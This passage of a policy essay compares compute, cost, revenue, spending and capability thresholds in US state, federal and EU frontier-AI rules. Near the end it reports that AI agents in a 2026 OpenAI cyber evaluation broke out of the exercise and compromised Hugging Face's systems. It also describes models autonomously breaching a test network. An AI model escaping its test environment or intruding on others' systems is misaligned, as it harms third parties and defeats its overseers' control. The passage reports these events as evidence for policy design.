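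The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A distilled model did not have to reach any particular number of operations. The bill as introduced set no minimum cost for distilled models either, so a student's small experiment could have produced what the bill called a frontier model. The legislature added a $5 million floor, which excluded such cases but still covered distilled models that cost a twentieth of the $100 million threshold for other models.

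The duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. Two later summaries give conditions that are not in the text the legislature passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the $100 million as annual spending, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds a minimum of $5 million for a single frontier model.

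The $100 million total made no difference to a company with a large frontier model of its own, because one such model already cost more than that. It mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled. For example, a company whose only frontier model was one it had distilled for $6 million was not a large developer and so had no duties under the act. In practice, the distillation clause mostly extended large developers' duties to the smaller models they made from their own large ones. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, similarly noted that the clause covered more models while the cost threshold limited the number of developers.

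### What New York removed, and why

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, only after the legislature had agreed to amend it. Her first proposal crossed out the original text and replaced it with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators resisted at first and then won some stronger provisions, City & State (2025) reported. The amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one.

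| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Distilled models | Over $5 million in compute cost, if distilled from a large frontier model | No separate rule |
| Companies with the fullest duties | At least one frontier model, and over $100 million in total compute cost for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
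| "Compute cost" | Final training run at average published US cloud prices | No definition |

The documented reasons concern the law as a whole and don't address whether training cost is a good metric or why the distillation clause was removed. Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in New York Law Journal, 2025). The National Law Review attributes the change from compute cost to revenue to her wish to match California and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment because it would give companies clearer expectations across state lines.

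The loss of that clause drew the sharpest criticism. According to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, supporters of the original bill had wanted it to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models by distillation. "They just let China off the hook," an unnamed source told the publication. But the clause would probably not have covered DeepSeek. The company's published cost for its V3 model was about $5.6 million, so even if V3 counted as a distilled frontier model, DeepSeek would have needed about 18 such models to exceed $100 million and become a large developer.

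The amendment narrowed the law in some ways and widened it in others. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes it as reducing the number of developers with the fullest duties. The law also no longer covers a small model that a large developer distils from its own frontier model, unless the small model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations. But it covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations regardless of what the training cost. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents even if its revenue is below $500 million. Under the first version, a developer whose only such model cost $90 million to train had no duties.

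### What "training cost" can mean

A developer's stated training cost can mean several things. The narrowest common figure covers only the final training run, at chip rental prices. A company that owns its chips could instead spread their purchase price over several years and charge the run for its share, plus electricity. A fuller figure would add failed runs and the smaller experiments used to plan the final one. The fullest would also include salaries and the cost of buying or producing data.

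New York's first RAISE Act used the narrowest figure. It defined "compute cost" as the cost of computation in the final training run only, priced at average published cloud rates in the United States, and so excluded experiments, staff and data. SB 1047 also counted only computation, but it did not specify whether to include a failed run on the way to the finished model.

An earlier version of SB 1047 also based penalties on cost, setting the maximum fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The final version used 10% of the market value of the computation instead. *sb 1047 is weakened* supports this particular change because it kept developers from reducing their fines through creative accounting.

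DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the definition of training cost matters. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report put the model's training cost at $5.576 million, and many people took this as the price of building a leading model. DeepSeek had trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It calculated the cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

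| What to count for DeepSeek-V3 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Only the last stage of training, at $2 per chip-hour | $10,000 |
| The run's share of the chips' price, if each cost $30,000 and lasted four years | $2.4 million |
| All official training of the model, at $2 per chip-hour | $5.6 million |
| Buying all 2,048 chips at $30,000 each | $61 million |
| Failed runs, experiments, staff and data | Not published |

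The chip price and four-year life in the table are assumptions, and the figures based on them leave out networking, buildings and electricity. The estimates for the same model differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Most of that range comes from the $10,000 figure, which covers only the last of the three stages in which DeepSeek trained V3. Because New York's legislature did not define "final training run", a developer could have argued that only this last stage counted. A court would probably have rejected the argument, given the purpose of the act, but a clear definition would have ruled it out.

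The result would also have been close under the ordinary reading. If V3 counted as a distilled frontier model, its $5.6 million cost was about 12% above New York's $5 million floor. At $1.79 per chip-hour instead of $2, the cost would have fallen below the floor. A developer would have had to decide which US price to use for a chip that Nvidia made for China.

The operation count doesn't depend on chip prices or accounting methods, although there are still disputes about which operations to include. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one.

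### Who can check the figure

Under both bills, the developer would have made the first estimate of cost. It has the records of which chips it used and for how long. To estimate the cost themselves, outsiders would have needed those records and a price for the chip time.

SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model and to assess whether the customer planned to train one. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request. Cost is in one respect easier for an operator to calculate than operations, because it can multiply chip-hours by a price without needing to know the utilisation, which it may be unable to observe. As with operation counts, this check is of little use if the developer owns its chips.

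The price is harder to establish. Cloud companies charge different rates for the same chip depending on contract length and order size, and large customers often negotiate discounts. New York's bill specified published prices, which excludes unpublished discounts, but did not specify which contracts to average. A company that trains on chips it designed for its own use may have no market price to cite. Both bills accepted the developer's own figure if it was reasonable, so a regulator with a higher estimate would presumably have had to show that the developer's figure was unreasonable, not just too low.

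Actual spending would be easier to audit, because there are invoices and payments to examine. But it would treat identical models differently if one developer had a better contract, and a company that buys computing power from its own parent could agree on almost any price.

An operation count does not depend on prices, and the model's design provides a second way to check it. Anyone can estimate the operations used to train a model if its developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens. To apply either state's cost test, they would also need the type of chip, the hours of use and the average rental price on the day training began, and neither bill named an official source for that price.

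## Does measuring the company work better than measuring the model?

In March 2026, New York replaced its training-cost tests with a test of the developer's revenue. A company-based trigger like this covers a developer because of what the company earns or spends, regardless of what any one model cost. American frontier AI laws use company size only to distinguish among developers that have already trained a model above a compute threshold.

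### The $500 million revenue test

California's SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 classify developers in two steps. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, together have more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. All their revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI.

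The revenue test determines how many duties a frontier developer has. In California, as Gluck explains, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. Only large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and send the state quarterly summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for failures to publish or report, but only from large developers, so a smaller company that doesn't publish its transparency report faces no such penalty.

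Large developers have further duties in the other two states. In New York, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing an ownership statement with the Department of Financial Services, and they share the cost of running the programme. Illinois will require them to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

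A revenue test is easy to apply. Before training a model, a company knows roughly what it earns, auditors check the figure, and listed companies publish it. The test also helps spare small businesses, since a company with $500 million in sales can afford a compliance team. But revenue is weak evidence of risk, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model with investors' money before it has any customers. California has not settled the matter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

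### Spending on AI in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, again makes cost a condition, but it measures a company's total spending on AI rather than the cost of training one model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Company test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
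|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None, only a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports when releasing models; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Public safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

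Averaged over three years, the large tier requires only about $17 million a year in revenue, a thirtieth of the states' figure, and about $333 million a year in AI spending. Spending therefore decides whether most companies are covered. The rolling 36-month period keeps a developer from dropping out of the tier after one year of low revenue or spending. It also delays coverage of new companies, since one that spends $400 million a year takes two and a half years to reach $1 billion.

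The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts as AI spending money attributable to developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. This presumably includes most of what the earlier cost tests left out, such as failed runs, experiments, researchers' pay and data. The bill counts an expense when the company pays or incurs it, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the cost of its chips over several years in its accounts.

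The bill does not count the cost of running a finished model for customers, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to divide their cost between the two uses. The bill also counts what the company paid for computing, whereas SB 1047 used market prices, so a laboratory that gets discounted computing from an investor would report less spending than a rival that paid full price for the same amount.

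The bill adds up the figures for a developer and its affiliates to stop companies from dividing their spending among subsidiaries. But its definition of "affiliate" mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent company that owns a developer directly. This is probably a drafting mistake.

The choice between revenue and spending would matter in practice because the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on the same subjects. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as rules it would override. In California, a company with a model above 10^26 operations, $600 million in annual revenue and $200 million in annual AI spending is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would instead count the company's AI spending over 36 months, which is $600 million. That would put it in the lowest tier, and it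 would no longer have to publish a framework.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal has a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act but a higher spending threshold. It would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation.

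This test differs from the others in three ways. Only revenue from AI counts, so a large company in another industry does not qualify through its ordinary sales. A developer can qualify through either revenue or spending, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires both. The test also has only one tier, so every covered developer has the full set of duties, including independent evaluation.

A covered developer's duties would extend beyond the model that brings it under the rules. Its six-monthly risk reports would have to cover all the models it offers to outsiders, including small ones trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, and any substantially riskier models it uses only internally.

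Anthropic presents the compute figure as an estimate of what it currently takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It thinks the amount needed may fall, in which case a capability threshold may make sense.

### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that the main trigger should be a characteristic of the company. Its illustrative statute uses a spending threshold instead of a compute threshold. It covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a new laboratory would have duties from the start of its first billion-dollar year. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office and, according to Ziosi, now works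 at OpenAI, one of the companies such a law would cover.

Their main argument is that much of the risk comes from a developer's activities as a whole. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method that the developer had guarded badly. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company might quietly abolish an internal committee meant to prevent such theft or sabotage. Rules about the properties of models would not address any of these failures.

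Models can also be riskier in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Neither might be very dangerous alone, but someone who could use both might do serious harm. A developer might also use a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, and the risk would depend partly on the staff and other software involved.

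They compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates medicines largely product by product, which makes sense because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers are more like banks because they keep modifying their systems after release and have to defend them against new attacks.

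These examples are a good argument for duties that cover the whole company, but a weaker one for a company-based trigger. SB 53 already requires large developers to deal with risks from internal use, though it only covers developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that combining a compute trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. This combination fails if a developer runs hundreds of small models together and none of them took more than 10^26 operations to train. The developer then has no duties under SB 53, even if the combined system is as dangerous as a single large model.

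Another argument for measuring the company is that companies change more slowly than technology. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. It could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A test based on company spending would have covered OpenAI regardless of how it built the model. Legislators would also not have to decide whether to count a failed training run that the developer restarted, or how to count the compute of a model that keeps learning after release.

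A company-based law can also avoid defining a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. It could require a developer to report regularly on major new capabilities it has found in any of its systems.

The claim about stability is more convincing for the list of leading companies than for their spending. If AI budgets keep growing, a fixed threshold of $1 billion will gradually cover companies further from the frontier. This would do fairly little harm, because a company with that budget can afford to comply. Disputes about what counts as AI research would also arise, but they would matter little for the leading companies if their spending is many times the threshold.

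Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider whether developers could evade a spending test by dividing their research among several companies. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious when only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Their argument seems right for a developer that splits itself up, but it applies less clearly to independent companies that share research and computing without any controlling the others.

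### Three invented developers

All these rules would cover a company with a leading model, billions in AI revenue and a similarly large research budget. They differ over less typical developers, such as the three hypothetical ones below. Each one's revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years, and all its AI spending is on research and development.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
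| Business | Research laboratory with no product | Start-up that publishes its models' weights | Retailer with its own general-purpose model |
| Compute for largest model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Annual revenue | $10 million | $40 million | $60 billion, including $200 million from AI |
| Annual AI spending | $2 billion | $150 million | $400 million |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer with lighter duties | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
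| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer, lowest tier | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53 treats Alder, the well-funded laboratory, as a small company because it has little revenue. The FRONTIER Act does the same because Alder's revenue over 36 months is only $30 million, even though it spent $6 billion in that time. If its revenue were a little over $20 million higher, the Act would require a safety framework and an annual audit.

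Under both laws, developers publish transparency reports when they release models to others, so Alder has nothing to publish as long as it doesn't release its model. It would have to report a critical safety incident, and under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary could restrict even its internal use of the model in an emergency. But the government would have little routine information on which to base such an order. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about this kind of internal risk, and both their spending test and Anthropic's would cover Alder.

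The FRONTIER Act's revenue floor is hard to justify when it exempts a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year. The floor may be meant to spare research groups that have no income to pay for compliance, but a laboratory with that budget can pay for an audit. Covering any company that meets either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold, as Anthropic proposes, would solve the problem.

Birch is the harder case. Suppose that better methods have made its model as capable as an older one that took ten times the compute, and that the model can help with a serious cyberattack. Birch publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. None of the three rules covers Birch. The EU's presumption has no company test, so it would cover Birch if Birch offered the model in Europe.

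A company-based trigger can cover a cheap model made by a rich company, but it will miss one made by a small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they "do not have any very good answer" if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading developers. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that society would still need to supervise the companies at the frontier. They may be right, but company-based rules would then help society learn about the newest risks without controlling every dangerous model.

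Cedar is the rich firm with a harmless model. Its shopping assistant is well behind the frontier, but SB 53 gives Cedar the same duties as the leading laboratories because of its large grocery revenue. The FRONTIER Act puts Cedar in the middle tier because it has spent $1.2 billion on AI in 36 months. Anthropic's proposal excludes Cedar under both its revenue test and its spending test.

Covering Cedar unnecessarily does little harm to Cedar but more to the regulator, which has few technical experts and would have to read Cedar's reports. Without the compute threshold, the states' revenue test would be useless, because it would cover large companies that have never trained a model. A spending test can come closer to working alone if it counts only research on general-purpose AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's does. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers AI of any kind, so it still needs the compute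 threshold to exclude, say, a car manufacturer that spends billions on driving software.

### Sacks and the leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, David Sacks objected to the bill's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

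He returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. He objected that the threshold was far below the frontier and, EconoTimes reports, argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small firms and independent developers. On this view, a safety law written by Anthropic would give it an advantage over smaller competitors.

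Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak, mostly on other grounds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act because the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model. By October 20, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

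The strength of Sacks's criticism depends heavily on whether the draft also had a company test. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as an incomplete translation of the company's June proposal into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This suggests, but does not establish, that the draft kept the proposal's conditions on revenue and spending. The accounts of Sacks's criticism in 24/7 Wall St. and EconoTimes mention only the compute figure. Sacks's objection is therefore easier to assess against the June proposal, which states its conditions explicitly.

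The objection about small firms mostly fails against that proposal, because a developer must meet both a compute condition and a financial one to be covered. Many start-ups could afford the $10 million or so that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs, but they would have no duties unless they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Birch has trained a model above the threshold and would still need more than six times its current budget to be covered. An independent developer would be far below both financial figures.

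Almost any company that meets the financial condition could easily reach the compute threshold. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research could pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP with 1% of its budget. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP but keeping the company test would exempt only businesses with large AI revenues or research budgets whose biggest models took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these would be companies like Cedar, with unremarkable models. Others might be very efficient developers whose models are unusually capable for their compute, and there is good reason for a safety law to cover them.

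The word "eventually" is the stronger part of Sacks's claim. Half a billion dollars in AI revenue is a lot for a start-up today, but many ordinary software companies could reach it as they add AI to their products. Anthropic's proposal does not define "AI-derived revenue", and adjusting the figure for inflation would not keep up with an industry growing much faster than prices. The proposal also does not specify whether a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's large model has developed a model requiring more than 10^25 FLOP. If it has, a software company could meet the compute condition without paying for a large training run, and whether the law covered it would depend only on its revenue.

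## How would a legal trigger based on capability work?

None of the American rules based on compute and company size would cover Birch, the hypothetical start-up with a cheap but dangerous model. A capability trigger could cover it, because such a trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of its developer or cost. To use one, a government must choose a dangerous task, decide how well a model must perform it before the law applies, and find someone to test models. The United States adopted a capability trigger in June 2026 but attached no compulsory duties to it.

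### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The process must also produce a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Read literally, the text in the Federal Register leaves the choice of threshold to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, who must consult the National Cyber Director and other officials. The Director presumably also decides which models exceed the threshold, since the order names nobody else to do so.

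The same departments had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. Another section directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities defend themselves, using covered models where appropriate. Designation therefore marks a model as useful to defenders as well as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar point about company thresholds, noting that many cyber skills are equally useful for attack and defence.

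The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, so a developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order's text already leaves one gap because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

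### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff went through it with selected companies the next day. People briefed on those meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They said that it did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

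If that account is right, the framework is broader than the order because it covers national security risks beyond hacking, but narrower because it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Exempting open models from a review before release is odd, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall published weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and the gap was narrower when it measured again. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps in cyber capability. But if the lag stays near that size, abilities that bring a closed model under review will reach exempt models within a year.

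The definition was no clearer to the industry by September 9, when Axios' second *Scoop* on the framework (2026) quoted a source who summed up the government's approach as "you know what I mean". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the same month that the administration had still not published the document. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on October 13, and there appears to have been no public version by early December.

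Smaller companies have the most obvious complaint, because a developer that did not attend the August briefing can't tell whether its next model would qualify for review, or prepare if it would. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of firms attended, and that smaller and open-source laboratories fear "government-approved" closed models will gain a market advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the framework published.

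Conner, who is also a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Both episodes came before the framework was finished, so they don't show the NSA's threshold at work, but they do suggest that refusing a "voluntary" review would be risky for a company. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to leaving such decisions to a president without published rules or review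 by the courts.

Governments have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on published questions and a detailed cyber test might also help attackers. This does not justify hiding the kind of ability being tested, the test conditions or the consequences of passing, which a government can publish without revealing the questions. Under a similar proposal in Tech Policy Press, officials would keep the benchmarks classified but publish a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

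### Designation by capability in the EU

The EU's capability trigger is the Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match the "high-impact" standard in Article 3(64). Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
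- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth item in the annex is mainly about tested capability. The first three describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how widely it is used. The annex gives no weights or minimum score, so a provider can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies. However, the Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and the Act requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

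The Commission does not appear to have announced a designation on these grounds by early December 2026. This is not strong evidence that the power is unworkable, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only that August and the compute presumption already covers the leading models. But without a designation, nobody knows what evidence of capability the Commission would find sufficient, or whether it could gather that evidence before a small but dangerous model had spread.

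### How companies define a dangerous capability

Developers' own safety policies contain more precise definitions than either government has written. These policies commit a company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. The definitions below come from the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as worded in the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

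| Company | Area | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, "Critical" level | Either find unknown flaws and develop working exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from a general goal alone |
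| Google DeepMind | Cybersecurity, first uplift level | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |

Testers would need different evidence for each company's threshold. OpenAI's describes what a model can do alone, so testers can give the model a task and see whether it succeeds. Anthropic's describes the difference a model makes to a person, so testers need to compare people who have the model with people who don't. Google DeepMind's describes extra harm in the world, which no laboratory test can measure directly, so the company has to combine test results with a forecast of who would attack whom.

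Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 show how much judgement remains even after a careful experiment. The company asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

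A company can decide such a case for itself because it only has to satisfy its own policy. If a statute used words like "significantly" or "severe", a developer facing a fine would dispute their meaning in court, and the regulator would have to defend a number that the experiment didn't settle.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

In the autumn of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into without human help. The designers of the institute's earlier ranges had planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, and experts had reviewed its security. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether models could discover a way in by themselves.

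| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's much easier ranges only in April. That range simulated a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) treats the difference as evidence of a rapid advance.

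The institute also concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, in particular the second half of the definition. Much of that wording fits, since the models worked from a general goal and carried out original security research, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Other parts fit less well. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more internal access than intended. They had no login credentials, but began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection or do lasting damage.

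If the same definition were in a statute, a court would have to decide whether an attack that begins inside a network is "end-to-end" and whether a network without active defenders is "hardened". OpenAI's rating did not depend on the answers. The company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on September 1, three months before the institute published its results, partly because experts had seen the model find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks.

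The test also measured only part of what determines the risk to the public. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, whereas OpenAI tightened those safeguards when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and limited the most advanced cyber functions to vetted users. Testing without safeguards is the right choice for a trigger, because safeguards can fail and anyone who stole the weights could remove them. Good safeguards should affect what a covered developer must do, as they do in the EU. If they exempted a model from coverage, nobody would have a duty to maintain them.

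### Results that come too late

Capability can't be tested until a model exists, so duties that apply during training, such as protecting the training run from theft, need another trigger. Review under the American framework comes especially late, up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, and officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to public release as possible. By then, the developer may have used the model internally for months.

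A model can be dangerous during the test itself. In 2026, AI agents taking a cyber evaluation at OpenAI broke out of the exercise and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen its controls. A legal duty to use secure test environments therefore has to apply before the developer knows whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

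Companies partly address this by testing models before training ends. They regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can evaluate them. In its first scaling policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. If a checkpoint at 2.5 × 10^25 operations seemed safe and methods stayed the same, the next test would come at 10^26 at the latest.

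A statute could impose some duties as soon as a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows that this can work in practice. On August 7, while the model was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It restricted the model's network access, strengthened protection of the weights and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It reached its final conclusion more than three weeks later.

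Two problems would remain. A checkpoint may lack skills that the model acquires in the last stages of training, so passing an early test offers limited reassurance. A rule about when to test also needs a countable quantity to determine when tests are due. Anthropic's policy was about capability, but it still scheduled tests by effective compute, which is a measure of input.

### How hard the testers try

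A successful attack proves that a model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it can't, because the failure may only reflect poor elicitation. According to Thesis9, the institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. It called even the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling".

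A model's test result can depend heavily on how many tokens it may use per attempt. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports on the institute's estimates of the longest cyber tasks that frontier models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For an estimate in February 2026, the institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it tested Mythos Preview in April, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, the highest limit it tried and forty times the February one. If a law set a passing score without fixing the token limit, whoever chose the limit would partly determine the result.

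Test results also depend on chance. If a model fails a test twelve times out of twelve, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, and a criminal group could easily afford 50 attempts at a few hundred dollars each. Regulators should therefore care less about average scores than about whether a determined attacker with a realistic budget would eventually succeed.

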